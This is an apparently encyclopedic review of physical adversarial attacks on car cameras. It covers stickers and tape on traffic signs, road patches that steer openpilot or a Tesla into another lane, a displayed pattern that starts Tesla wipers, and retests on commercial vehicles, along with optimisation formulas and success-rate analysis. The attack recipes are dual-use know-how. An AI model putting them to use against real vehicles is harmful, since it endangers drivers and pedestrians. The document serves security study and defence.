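# Physical attacks on vehicle cameras: displayed images, stickers, and tampering with the lens or sensor

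## How a driving system uses its camera, and where an attacker can interfere

A physical attack on a vehicle camera misleads an automated driving system by altering what the camera records, without access to the vehicle's software or network. The attacker might put a printed pattern on a road sign, show a picture on a roadside screen, stick something on the lens or shine a light into it. Self-driving cars and the driver-assistance functions in ordinary cars are both exposed to these attacks because they use cameras to find lanes, signs, vehicles and people, and rely on neural networks to interpret the images.

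The underlying weakness has been known since 2013, when researchers found that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make a neural network misread it. Such changes can also work on a real object in front of a camera, although this was unclear for some years and the conditions vary considerably between attacks. An attack that fools the network may not make the vehicle do anything dangerous, and testing whether it does is harder.

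### From the scene to the steering

A camera frame starts as light from the scene. The survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) divides the frame's path into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application.

The lens focuses light onto an image sensor, a grid of elements that measure light. These elements cannot distinguish colours, so a colour filter array sits on top of them. The most common array, the Bayer pattern, repeats a block of one red, one blue and two green filters. Car cameras often use variants with some clear filters. A circuit then converts the measurements into numbers, often one row at a time. Some light attacks exploit this row-by-row process, called a rolling shutter. Many automotive sensors also combine several measurements of the same scene to keep both very dark and very bright areas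 readable.

The image signal processor then fills in the missing colours at each pixel from the neighbouring ones, a step called demosaicing. It may also correct colour and tone, remove noise, and scale, crop or compress the picture. The neural network therefore receives a processed estimate of the scene. Software often also uses the finished image to set the exposure for later ones, so a bright object in one corner can change how the camera renders everything else.

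An object detector then draws boxes around the objects in the frame and labels them. *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) represents each detection as a box, a confidence score and a list of class probabilities. The detector handles one frame at a time, and a tracker links its detections across frames into objects with a position and a speed. A typical tracker uses a Kalman filter (a standard way to combine a prediction with a noisy measurement) to predict where each object's box should be in the next frame, then matches the new detections to the predictions.

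Detectors make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, so trackers do not rely on a single frame. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes two thresholds. The tracker creates an object only after the detector has found it in a set number of consecutive frames, and drops it only after a set number of frames without a match. A planner uses the tracked objects to choose a path and a speed, and a controller turns that plan into steering, throttle and braking. As the vehicle moves, the next frame shows the scene from a new position.

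Some systems don't have these separate stages. An end-to-end driving model maps camera images directly to a planned path or steering, so it may have no explicit tracker to filter out a brief error. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on such models, points out that errors can cascade because each output affects later inputs, and that this setting has had little study. Another survey abbreviated *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) excludes end-to-end driving from its analysis of 121 papers.

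### Three places to interfere

A *scene-side attack* changes something in the camera's view, such as a sign, a road surface or a screen. One type is the false object image, often called a phantom, which is a displayed or projected picture that the vehicle treats as a real object. The attacker doesn't have to touch the vehicle, and every passing car is exposed to the same altered sign. The drawback for the attacker is that the sign's size and angle in the image keep changing as the car moves.

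In a *camera-side attack*, the attacker changes the lens, its cover or what sits directly in front of them, for instance by putting a translucent sticker on the lens. The attacker needs access to the vehicle, but the alteration then stays in the same position in the image wherever the vehicle goes. It has to work against whatever scene is behind it.

*Sensor interference* uses light, electromagnetic signals or sound to disturb how the camera records an image. For example, sound can disturb a camera with movable lenses, and a strong beam of light can saturate the sensor. This report classifies blinding lights as sensor interference because they disrupt the image at the sensor, although Kühr and colleagues classify them under the physical world because the lamp is in the scene.

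An attack can also be *static*, such as a sticker that stays the same once placed, or *dynamic*, such as an image from a screen or projector that can change while the vehicle drives.

### How an adversarial example works

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and adjust an image's pixels to increase the loss, using the gradient to determine which direction to change each pixel. Changing one pixel slightly has almost no effect, but small changes to many pixels, all of which increase the loss, can add up to a different output. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

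Wu and colleagues give a compact version of the recipe, where $x$ is the image, $\delta$ the change to it and $L$ the loss:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\delta))\big)$$

Each round changes every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection then limits the total change to any pixel value to at most $\epsilon$. Repeating this on one image tailors the change to that image. Cycling through many images while keeping a single $\delta$ produces a *universal perturbation*, one fixed change that makes the model err on many inputs.

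The recipe assumes that the attacker can write directly to the pixels. A physical attacker can only alter an object and hope that the right pixels result. The problem then becomes finding the allowed change that maximises the model's expected error over many views:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[L\big(f(t(x,\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a scene, $f$ the model and $y$ the correct output. The function $t$ is one way in which distance, light and the camera turn the altered scene into an image, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over scenes and views. The set $\Delta$ contains the changes the attacker can make, such as the colours a printer can produce within a given outline or the pictures a display can show. An *adversarial patch* is a change that consists of a bounded pattern placed in the scene. Attackers who want one particular wrong answer maximise the probability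 of that answer instead. Some physical attacks, such as shining a blinding lamp or showing a plain picture of a pedestrian, need no optimisation.

### Why the change must survive the trip to the sensor

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) note in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that early printed adversarial images could fool a classifier through a phone camera facing the page almost directly, but that those made by standard methods tended to fail when viewpoint, lighting and camera noise varied. Some researchers concluded that physical attacks were no real threat, according to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019).

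A printed attack pattern is fragile because printing, viewing conditions and the camera's own processing all alter it. At a distance, neighbouring details merge into one pixel, and viewing the pattern from an angle compresses it. The printer and sunlight shift its colours. Demosaicing and noise removal then mix neighbouring pixels, which can remove the fine structure that an attack relies on.

Athalye and colleagues included these distortions in the optimisation, a method they named expectation over transformation. At each step the program applies random transformations (a rotation, a rescaling, a change of brightness, some noise) to the current pattern and computes the gradient through the transformed versions. A detail that works from only one angle adds little to the average result, so the process favours features that work from most angles. For real objects, they also modelled colour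 errors in 3D printing.

In simulation, the flat images produced the chosen wrong label under 96.4% of random transformations, and the 3D models did so in 83.4% of random poses. The classifier also labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a 3D-printed baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100. Making an attack work under a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger, more visible change.

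An attack's success also depends on which views the attacker averages over. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, found that earlier attacks on stop signs sampled the sign's size in the image uniformly, which does not match the sizes a camera records as the car approaches. An object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a sign doubles in size between 40 and 20 metres and again between 20 and 10 metres. At constant speed, the first doubling takes twice as many frames as the second. The number of frames at a given size $s$ falls off as $1/s^2$, so the sign is small in most frames. In one simulated comparison, an attack optimised for a narrow range of small sizes hid the sign in 70.5% of frames on average, against 51.9% for one optimised over a wide range.

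All of this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the victim model's internals and can compute the gradients directly. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker doesn't know the internals, and a common substitute is *transfer*, which means building the attack against an available model and hoping it works on the victim model. Transfer is the realistic case because commercial driving software is mostly closed, but it is unreliable. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and car on four commercial vehicles, and two worked.

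### What an attack success rate measures

The *attack success rate* is the share of frames or trials in which an attack had its intended effect, as each paper defines it. Most papers count frames at the detector's output, but the vehicle acts on the tracker's output, which can differ widely from the detector's.

For a camera running at 30 frames per second, Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation that the tracker create an object after 6 consecutive detections and drop it after 60 frames without one. Wang and colleagues report that Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, uses 4 detections and 6 frames. The table shows what happens at this frame rate when the tracker is already following a car ahead and an attack makes the detector miss that car in nine of every ten frames. It also covers two cases in which an attacker tries to create a car that is not there.

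| What the detector does | Success rate per frame | Tracker setting (create, drop) | What the planner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a real car in 9 of every 10 frames | 90% | 6, 60 | The car, throughout |
| Misses a real car in 9 of every 10 frames | 90% | 4, 6 | No car, once six misses in a row have passed |
| Reports a false car in 5 of every 6 frames | 83% | 6, 60 | No false car |
| Reports a false car in 6 consecutive frames out of 300 | 2% | 6, 60 | A false car for about two seconds |

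The example spaces the misses evenly, but a real detector's misses will be irregular. If the detector missed the object in each frame independently with a probability of 90%, the chance of 60 misses in a row from any given frame would be about 0.2%, and the chance of six in a row would be 53%. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack that only hides an object needs a success rate above 98% to defeat a tracker with the 60-frame setting. In their tests, though, such attacks still worked up to about a quarter of the time with fewer frames, because an object that reappears away from its predicted position may no longer match its old track.

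An average over frames also does not show where along the road the attack succeeded. In 2023 Wang and colleagues measured detection rates for printed stop signs outdoors and fed them into a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller. The best earlier attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, averaged over distances from 4 to 45 metres. But none of the earlier attacks tested made the car run past the stop line at 25 to 35 miles per hour, because the tracker was always tracking the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. The 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect, because that detector never found even a clean sign beyond 20 metres and, averaged the same way, missed it in about 66% of frames.

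Such attacks can still be harmful. In the same study, concentrating the optimisation on the distances where a missed sign still matters raised the share of runs that crossed the line from zero to about 70% on average. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the difference between an attack's effect on the detector and its effect on the vehicle as a reason to test attacks on hardware, with the whole driving loop running.

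Production cars may add a longer memory than any tracker has. In three of the four commercial vehicles that Wang and colleagues tested, a sign shown for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car drove past its location. To hide a sign from such a car an attack has to succeed on every stretch of the approach long enough for the car to register the sign, whereas a fake sign has to succeed on only one. If $f_j$ is the success rate on stretch $j$ out of $m$, then

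$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

With five stretches and a rate of 50% on each, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. These figures hold only if the stretches are independent. A patch that works at 20 metres probably has a better than average chance of working at 15, so the true rate for hiding may be somewhat higher.

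An attacker can also target the tracker. Jia and colleagues erased a car's real box and drew a false one slightly to the side, which the tracker accepted as the same car moving in a new direction. Attacking three frames was enough to succeed nearly 100% of the time. The tracker then kept the false track until the drop threshold, and did not pick up the real car again until it had received enough new detections. They tested this by editing pixels in 20 recorded video clips, so the attack remains to be shown with a printed patch on the road.

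Wu and colleagues disrupted tracking by attacking only the detector. In a driving simulator, they flooded two detectors with false boxes, again by changing pixels. Trackers using the weaker detector fell from 53–56% to 15–17% on a standard tracking score, and those using the other detector fell to 25–27%. A single universal perturbation did less damage, and most of its false boxes were labeled as birds or chairs, which a system that mainly tracks vehicles would often discard. The experiment did not include a planner acting on the tracker's output.

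## Printed stickers on traffic signs and roads

Most physical attacks on traffic sign recognition use printed stickers or posters, which are cheap and require no access to a vehicle. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) introduced an early method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. RP2 makes a neural network misread a stop sign that people can still read easily, and later studies still use the method for comparison.

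### How RP2 designs a sticker

RP2 averages over many views of an object, as Athalye and colleagues did, and adds two limits that a real sign imposes. The attacker can change the sign but not the background behind it, and a printer cannot produce every colour. RP2 looks for the pattern $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

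The last term pushes the classifier $f$ toward $y^*$, the wrong label that the attacker wants. Each $x_i$ is a picture of the sign, and the loss $J$ is small when $f$ outputs $y^*$. $T_i$ rotates and scales the pattern to match the sign's position in each picture. Eykholt and colleagues expected computer-generated variations of the pictures to miss some physical effects, so they also used real photographs taken at different distances and angles.

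The mask $M$ is a grid of zeros and ones. Multiplying the pattern by the mask removes everything outside the chosen regions, and the first term of the formula keeps the remaining change small. To choose the regions, the researchers first ran the optimisation over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. The pixels that still changed showed where the classifier was most sensitive. The researchers then drew a mask over those areas, shaped to look like graffiti, and ran the optimisation again. They reasoned that people are used to seeing graffiti on signs and ignore it.

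NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce:

$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p\,\in R(\delta)}\ \prod_{p'\in P}|\hat p-p'|$$

$R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the pattern and $P$ is the set of printable colours. For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies together that colour's distances from all the printable colours. If the colour is printable, one of those distances is zero, so the product is zero.

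Eykholt and colleagues tested the altered stop signs on two classifiers they had trained, LISA-CNN (American signs) and GTSRB-CNN (German signs, with American stop signs substituted). They photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, then filmed it with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour. The percentages below are the share of images that received the attacker's chosen label, which was a speed limit of 45 for LISA-CNN and 80 for GTSRB-CNN.

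| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary photographs | Frames from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign, resembling a faded sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | No test |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these attacks succeeded by a small margin. From 5 feet away at an angle of 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the stop sign with black and white stickers a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being a stop sign. The moving-car figures come from every tenth frame of two recordings per sign. All the attacks were white-box.

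The researchers also cropped every image by hand so that the sign always filled it the same way. When they used partly random crops instead, the black and white stickers produced the chosen label less often, in 70% of images for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still gave some wrong label in 90% of images, and GTSRB-CNN did so in all of them.

### Whether the stickers fool a detector

The cropping became the centre of a dispute, because a car's camera records a whole street and an object detector has to find the sign before the sign can be read. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the published RP2 pictures and videos through two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the pictures. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as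 real ones.

Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why a cropped image is a poor substitute for a detector's input. Cropping tightly and resizing to a standard format removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the classifier receives nearly the same picture every time. A detector's boxes are less exact, so the pattern shifts within the box. Detectors also use pixels outside the box. In addition, the RP2 classifiers worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, where an attacker needs to change fewer pixels to alter the result.

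The random-crop results support part of this argument, since the chosen label became less common when the crops were less exact. They don't explain why the detectors were almost unaffected. A simpler explanation is that Eykholt and colleagues had optimised the stickers against two small classifiers, so running them through YOLO tested whether the attack transferred to a very different network. Lu and colleagues concluded only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fools a detector, and left open whether one could exist.

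*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) repeated the finding that Faster R-CNN reliably detects the original signs. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) used an extended version of RP2 to optimise against a detector directly. It describes posters and stickers that make a detector miss a stop sign, and other stickers that make it detect a stop sign where there is none. *ShapeShifter* (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN with much more visible patterns. According to the paper, a person would probably notice them but would still know that the object was a stop sign.

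Later measurements leave little doubt that printed patterns can fool a detector the attacker knows. In their 2024 study of commercial cars, Wang and colleagues also printed three published attacks and tested each outdoors on the detector it was designed for. The attacks hid a stop sign in 48% to 87% of frames on average. The limitation that Lu and colleagues found in the original stickers therefore does not apply to detector attacks in general.

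Another objection, made in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), is that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes much less skill than optimising a sticker. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. This is a good argument against treating hidden signs as a special danger of adversarial patches. It is weaker when the attacker wants the car to read a different sign, such as another speed limit, because covering the sign or knocking it down would not achieve that.

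### Tape on a speed-limit sign

The first reported attacks on commercial cars targeted speed-limit signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* claimed in 2019 that printed signs, designed without knowledge of the car's recognition model, consistently fooled a production car's sign recognition in real driving. A simpler demonstration drew more attention the following year. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1 in an automated driving test* (Beene, 2020) reported on 19 February that researchers at the security company McAfee had made a Tesla speed up by putting tape on a sign.

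McAfee's team first tested optimised stickers on its own classifier, connected to a webcam. The stickers that worked there also worked on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, whose displays showed a 35 mph sign as 85. The team then removed the stickers one at a time, and the attack still worked when only a short strip of black tape remained, lengthening the middle bar of the 3.

The tape may have worked simply because a longer middle bar makes a 3 look more like an 8. It is a scene-side attack but hardly an adversarial patch, since a person could think of it without a model or an optimiser. It also shows that a camera in a production car could be easier to fool than the researchers' own classifier, which needed several stickers in particular places.

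The misread sign could also affect the car's speed. These Teslas had a cruise control that could adopt the detected speed limit, but only when the driver double-tapped a lever, so the tape alone could not make the car speed up. In the demonstration, the car began accelerating towards 85, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed.

The vulnerable cars used Tesla's first-generation driver-assistance hardware, with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye built around its EyeQ3 chip. McAfee could not reproduce the misreading on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, though it described this testing as very limited. Newer Teslas at the time no longer used Mobileye's cameras and did not appear to read traffic signs. McAfee had told Tesla and Mobileye about the misreading in autumn 2019, and neither announced a plan to change the older system.

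### A false lane for a Tesla

Attacks on the road surface can be more direct than attacks on signs, because the car steers by what it detects there. Jing, Tang and colleagues, in *Too Good to Be Safe*, describe how researchers including members of Tencent's Keen Security Lab made a Tesla Model S follow a lane that did not exist. (The lab also set off a Tesla's automatic wipers with a displayed image.)

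The researchers took apart the car's software to find the image that went into its lane detector and the map of lane lines that came out. They did not need the network's internal weights. Instead, a search program drew small bright marks on the input image, recorded the resulting lane map and adjusted the marks to raise a score:

$$S=\frac{\text{visibility of the false lane}}{\text{visibility of the marks}}$$

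The program defined each mark by its real size and position on the road, so the best result could be made into stickers without converting pixels back into physical measurements.

Jing and colleagues concluded that the lane detector was too sensitive. A detector must respond to faint marks to follow worn or dirty lane lines, but this one also responded to marks much thinner than any lane line. On the road, white stickers made it detect a false lane in both bright and dark conditions, and the effect was strongest when the stickers ran parallel to the car's direction of travel.

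The most serious test took place at a crossroads, where the real lane lines stop for a stretch. The car, steering itself at more than 40 km/h, followed the stickers to the left and ended up 5.1 metres off course in the oncoming lane. The test demonstrated the full attack on a real vehicle, from the physical sticker to the steering, but the paper reports no success rate over repeated runs, and the software dates from 2018.

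Jing and colleagues argue that a driver could not have intervened, because the swerve took 0.918 seconds and people need at least 1.2 seconds to react to something unexpected. But a car that starts out driving straight would have to accelerate sideways at 12 m/s² or more to move 5.1 metres in that time, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. The real swerve must have taken longer, so an attentive driver may have had some time to correct it. Tesla confirmed that the stickers could change the car's behaviour and said that drivers must pay full attention while the car is steering itself.

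### Why a steering attack has to last

The Tesla followed the false lane where there were no real lane lines. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) asked whether an attacker could steer a car out of a properly marked lane. They targeted openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can install in many ordinary cars. The attack uses a large printed patch that looks like a dirty road repair. The patch leaves the painted lane lines unchanged and uses only shades of grey darker than those lines.

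Openpilot limits how fast the steering can turn, so fooling the lane detector in one frame moves the car at most 0.3 millimetres sideways at 45 mph before the next frame arrives. The attack therefore has to work for many frames in a row, even as it changes the car's path. If the detected lane bends to the left, the car steers left. The camera then records the road from slightly further left and at a new angle, and the patch appears in a different part of the image. A patch optimised for the undisturbed drive would soon appear in views that the optimisation did not cover.

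The researchers therefore simulated the whole loop while they designed the patch. With $S_t$ for the car's position and heading at frame $t$, and $P$ for the patch, each round has the form

$$X_t=\mathrm{view}(P,S_t),\qquad \tau_t=\mathrm{steer}(X_t,S_t),\qquad S_{t+1}=\mathrm{move}(S_t,\tau_t)$$

The program starts with an ordinary recording of the road. It converts each frame to a view from above, inserts the patch, and shifts and rotates the picture to match where the car would be by that time. It then converts the picture back to the camera's view and runs openpilot on it to get a steering command $\tau_t$. A simple model of vehicle motion computes the car's next position from this command, and the program uses that position for the next frame.

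The optimiser needs gradients, and openpilot's steering controller does not provide usable ones, so Sato and colleagues left the controller out of the optimisation. The controller is designed to follow a path down the middle of the detected lane, and they optimised the patch to bend that path as strongly as possible to one side.

The feedback made the attack succeed much more often. For comparison, the researchers built a second patch using only random shifts and rotations of a single frame, as Athalye and colleagues did. With a 36-metre patch, the full method succeeded in 100% of scenarios and the simpler one in 50%. At 12 metres, the figures were 66% and 0%. The researchers also tried drawing plain white lines across the lane, a stronger version of Keen Lab's idea, which succeeded in 54% of scenarios at 36 metres and 2.5% at 12. Short stickers that work on roads without lane lines may therefore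 have little effect on marked roads.

### What Sato and colleagues tested on a real car

Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it made the car leave its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as a driver's average reaction time to a road hazard. They tested different parts of the attack in four ways.

| Test | Source of the image | Motion of the car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
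| Recorded drives | Real footage with the patch added digitally | Calculated | Success in at least 97.5% of 80 scenarios, after 0.9 seconds on average |
| Paper road at 1:12 scale | Real camera and printed patch | None | Steering command of 24.5° to the left, against 0.9° to the right without the patch |
| Driving simulator | Simulated | Simulated | Collision with a barrier or truck in every run |
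| Toyota Camry | None needed, because software inserted a false lane | Real | Collision with cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs, against 0 of 10 without the attack |

The Camry test did not use a patch on the road. The researchers replaced the lane detector's output with values recorded in the simulator, so the test shows only what a real car does once the lane detector is wrong. The paper-road experiment, in which the camera stood still, tested whether a printed patch can make the detector wrong. The resulting steering command was within about 5% of the one the design program predicted, and the attack worked under 12 lighting levels. The brightest was 1,210 lux, equivalent to an overcast midday. Wang and colleagues measured 25,000 lux or more on the sunny afternoons when they tested their signs, so the paper-road experiment did not cover strong sunlight.

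No single test covered the whole attack, from a printed patch to a moving car. Sato and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that openpilot would not engage on their Camry below 28 mph and that they had no private track. All the tests used openpilot. Patches built for one version of its lane detector worked on another 63% of the time on average. That helps an attacker, but it is weak evidence about whether the patches would work on other companies' systems.

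The Camry's lane departure warning never sounded, because openpilot supplies it using the same lane detector that the attack had corrupted. Toyota's own collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking never triggered, which the researchers attribute to a deliberately cautious design that avoids braking for false alarms. Cardboard also reflects radar poorly, so a real barrier or truck might have produced a different response.

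### Retesting sign attacks on commercial cars

A study by Wang and colleagues, presented at a security conference in 2025, was the first broad test of the sign attacks on production vehicles. Only two of the 30 combinations they tested worked.

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't say which four they tested or which result belongs to which car. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one, labelled C2, recognised both. On each car they tried RP2 and two later attacks, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). In earlier physical tests, all three had worked on detection models other than the ones they were built against. The researchers built each attack against two publicly available detectors,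 YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They ran the tests at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, with three runs per combination.

Both successes involved C2 and the stop sign. RP2 built against Faster R-CNN hid the sign in all three runs, as did SIB built against YOLO v5. Each attack failed when built against the other detector. No attack hid a speed-limit sign from any car. FTE failed completely, although its creators had reported fooling a commercial vehicle they did not name. Transfer rates in the original papers were 19%, 46% and 90%, averaging 52%, compared with 7% here.

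Several features of the test affect how to interpret the 7% figure. No code for the original attacks was publicly available, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with help from the original researchers. The rebuilt versions performed about as well as the originals or better on known detectors. Wang and colleagues ran each combination only three times, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. They judged success by the car's display, counting a sign as hidden if the display did not show it when the driver needed it. The test therefore did not measure whether a car would have stopped by itself.

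### How remembering a sign changes the result

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory for a long time. They suggest that this explains much of the failure, since an attack that hides a sign has to keep it hidden for the whole approach.

To estimate how much this would weaken the published attacks, the researchers measured each one in 5-metre bands from 0 to 30 metres and combined the results. The table shows the white-box results.

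| Attack and detector | Frames with the stop sign hidden, on average | Weakest distance band | Estimated success against a car that remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
| SIB on YOLO v3 | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

The RP2 attack hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but failed at close range, where a car that remembers signs it has detected would register it. Against six detectors they were not designed for, the attacks succeeded in an average of 39% of frames, but their estimated success rate against a car with such a memory was 13%.

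These estimates depend heavily on how quickly a car stores a sign in memory, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The experiments show only that one second is enough. Wang and colleagues averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to one second to get their published figure of 45.1%. At 30 mph, their formula gives SIB a success rate of about 70% if the car needs one second and less than 0.1% if it needs 0.05 seconds.

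Speed matters for the same reason. A car at 5 mph takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, while one at 30 mph takes just over two. If the car needs one second to register the sign and the attack succeeds on 90% of those one-second stretches, the sign stays hidden for the whole approach in 24% of cases at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. The attacks may therefore have been harder to carry out in the rooftop tests than they would be on a normal road.

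Memory also can't explain every failed attack. The car that recognised only stop signs had forgotten them 20 seconds after they disappeared, the shortest interval tested, yet all six attacks on it failed. A memory shorter than that may have helped it resist them, but the simpler explanation is that the attacks did not transfer to its detector. C2 had a long memory, and two attacks still defeated it in every run.

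Treating a remembered sign as a failed attack can also understate the danger. A car that first registers a stop sign 8 metres away counts as having detected it, but at 35 mph it cannot stop in that distance. An attack that hides the sign only at long range could therefore have an estimated success rate close to zero and still cause a car to run through a junction.

Another version of the SIB attack makes a detector report a stop sign where there is none, and in this case memory helps the attacker. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with memory included, this version succeeds 88% of the time on the detector it was designed for and 64% on others, compared with 45% and 12% for the version that hides a sign. On the four cars, they tested only the version that hides a sign, so they have not measured this advantage on real vehicles.

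### One sticker for many signs, and patterns that look like wear

RP2 needs a new design for every kind of sign. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) looked for a physical version of a universal perturbation: a plain black or white rectangle that would cause errors when placed in the same position on any sign. Their program found the area shared by several sign shapes, tried rectangles of many sizes throughout it, and kept the position that gave the wrong labels the highest average confidence. One or two rectangles were usually enough to make the classifier misread all the signs, most often as a pedestrian crossing.

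Etim and Szefer's experiment is too narrow to support the word "universal". They used three Street View images, showing a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign, and no physical signs. They chose the position using the same three images on which they report the results, and did not try the rectangles on other signs. The classifier was LISA-CNN, which Eykholt and colleagues had attacked eight years earlier, so the objection that a car needs a detector applies here too. The most effective single black rectangle measured 40% by 50% of the sign, so it may work mainly by hiding the sign's text or symbol.

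Other designs are disguised as ordinary damage. RP2's full-sign poster looks like a faded stop sign and its stickers look like graffiti, while the road patch looks like dirt. Etim and Szefer also mention attacks that use leaves or shadows. Some patches avoid notice by having no effect until sound or a laser disturbs the camera.

Making an attack look like wear restricts the attacker, and how much this reduces success varies. When Eykholt and colleagues limited the change on a right-turn sign to a subtle fading of its arrow, the classifier was wrong from all 15 positions but gave the chosen label from only 11. Sato and colleagues found a smaller reduction. Their least visible road patch succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios, compared with 100% for the more visible ones. They also showed pictures of the patches to 100 people. At 2.5 seconds before the attack would take effect, fewer than 15% said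 they would take over the steering for either of the two less visible versions, about the same as for a clean road patch.

Ordinary wear can cause the same errors. *ShapeShifter* includes photographs of real stop signs with graffiti, stickers or weather damage that a detector misread but a person would read easily. After a crash, it could therefore be hard to tell whether a sign had been deliberately altered to fool the detector or just neglected.

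## False objects shown on monitors, billboards and by projectors

An attacker who uses a screen or projector can choose when a picture appears and leave nothing behind. The picture may be an optimised pattern or a plain image of a person or road sign. Researchers have fooled production cars with both kinds.

### An image that starts the wipers

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how an image on a television started the wipers of a Tesla Model S with 2018 software when the windscreen was dry. Most cars detect rain with a simple optical sensor, but this one used a wide-angle camera and a neural network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the windscreen is to be wet.

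The researchers first worked digitally, replacing the camera image inside the car's computer and reading the network's score. They couldn't compute gradients because much of the network was in compiled code, and each attempt took at least a second, which ruled out methods that need very many attempts. They therefore used particle swarm optimisation, which scores a group of random changes to the image (here 50), then moves each one towards a mixture of its own best version so far and the best version found by any of them. One run raised the score of a dry image from 0.0113 to 0.8204 with a change that people could hardly see. When the researchers fed this image to the car, the wipers ran fast.

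That result did not carry over directly to a real scene. The network uses the whole view, since drops can land anywhere on the glass, but an attacker outside the car controls only part of it. Confining the change to a patch lowered the score, though not below the level that starts the wipers, and the researchers still found the patch's shape and brightness hard to reproduce physically. They therefore ran the search on the real equipment, showing a pattern on the screen, recording it with the car's camera, reading the score and adjusting the pattern. This meant they did not have to model how the screen's colours would look to the camera.

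Random black and white dots barely raised the score, perhaps because the camera could not resolve them. Worley noise, a computer-graphics texture that can resemble stone or water, worked much better. According to the lab, the final picture had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

The report gives no score or success rate for the television test. Tesla replied, in a statement that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, that drivers would not face a television directly in front of the windscreen and can always switch the wipers to manual. The lab suggested that an attacker could use a roadside screen or the advertising displays in the rear windows of Chinese taxis. But the wide-angle lens made the television look small even in the lab's test, and a roadside screen would probably fill much less of the image. The test is better evidence that someone can optimise a displayed pattern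 against a closed commercial network than that wipers are at risk. Later work used screens to show adversarial patches to object detectors.

### Projected signs and pedestrians

In *MobilBye* (2019), Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues projected pictures of ordinary speed-limit signs in front of a car with a Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera and small display that owners can add to an existing vehicle. The device reads signs and warns the driver, but it doesn't steer or brake.

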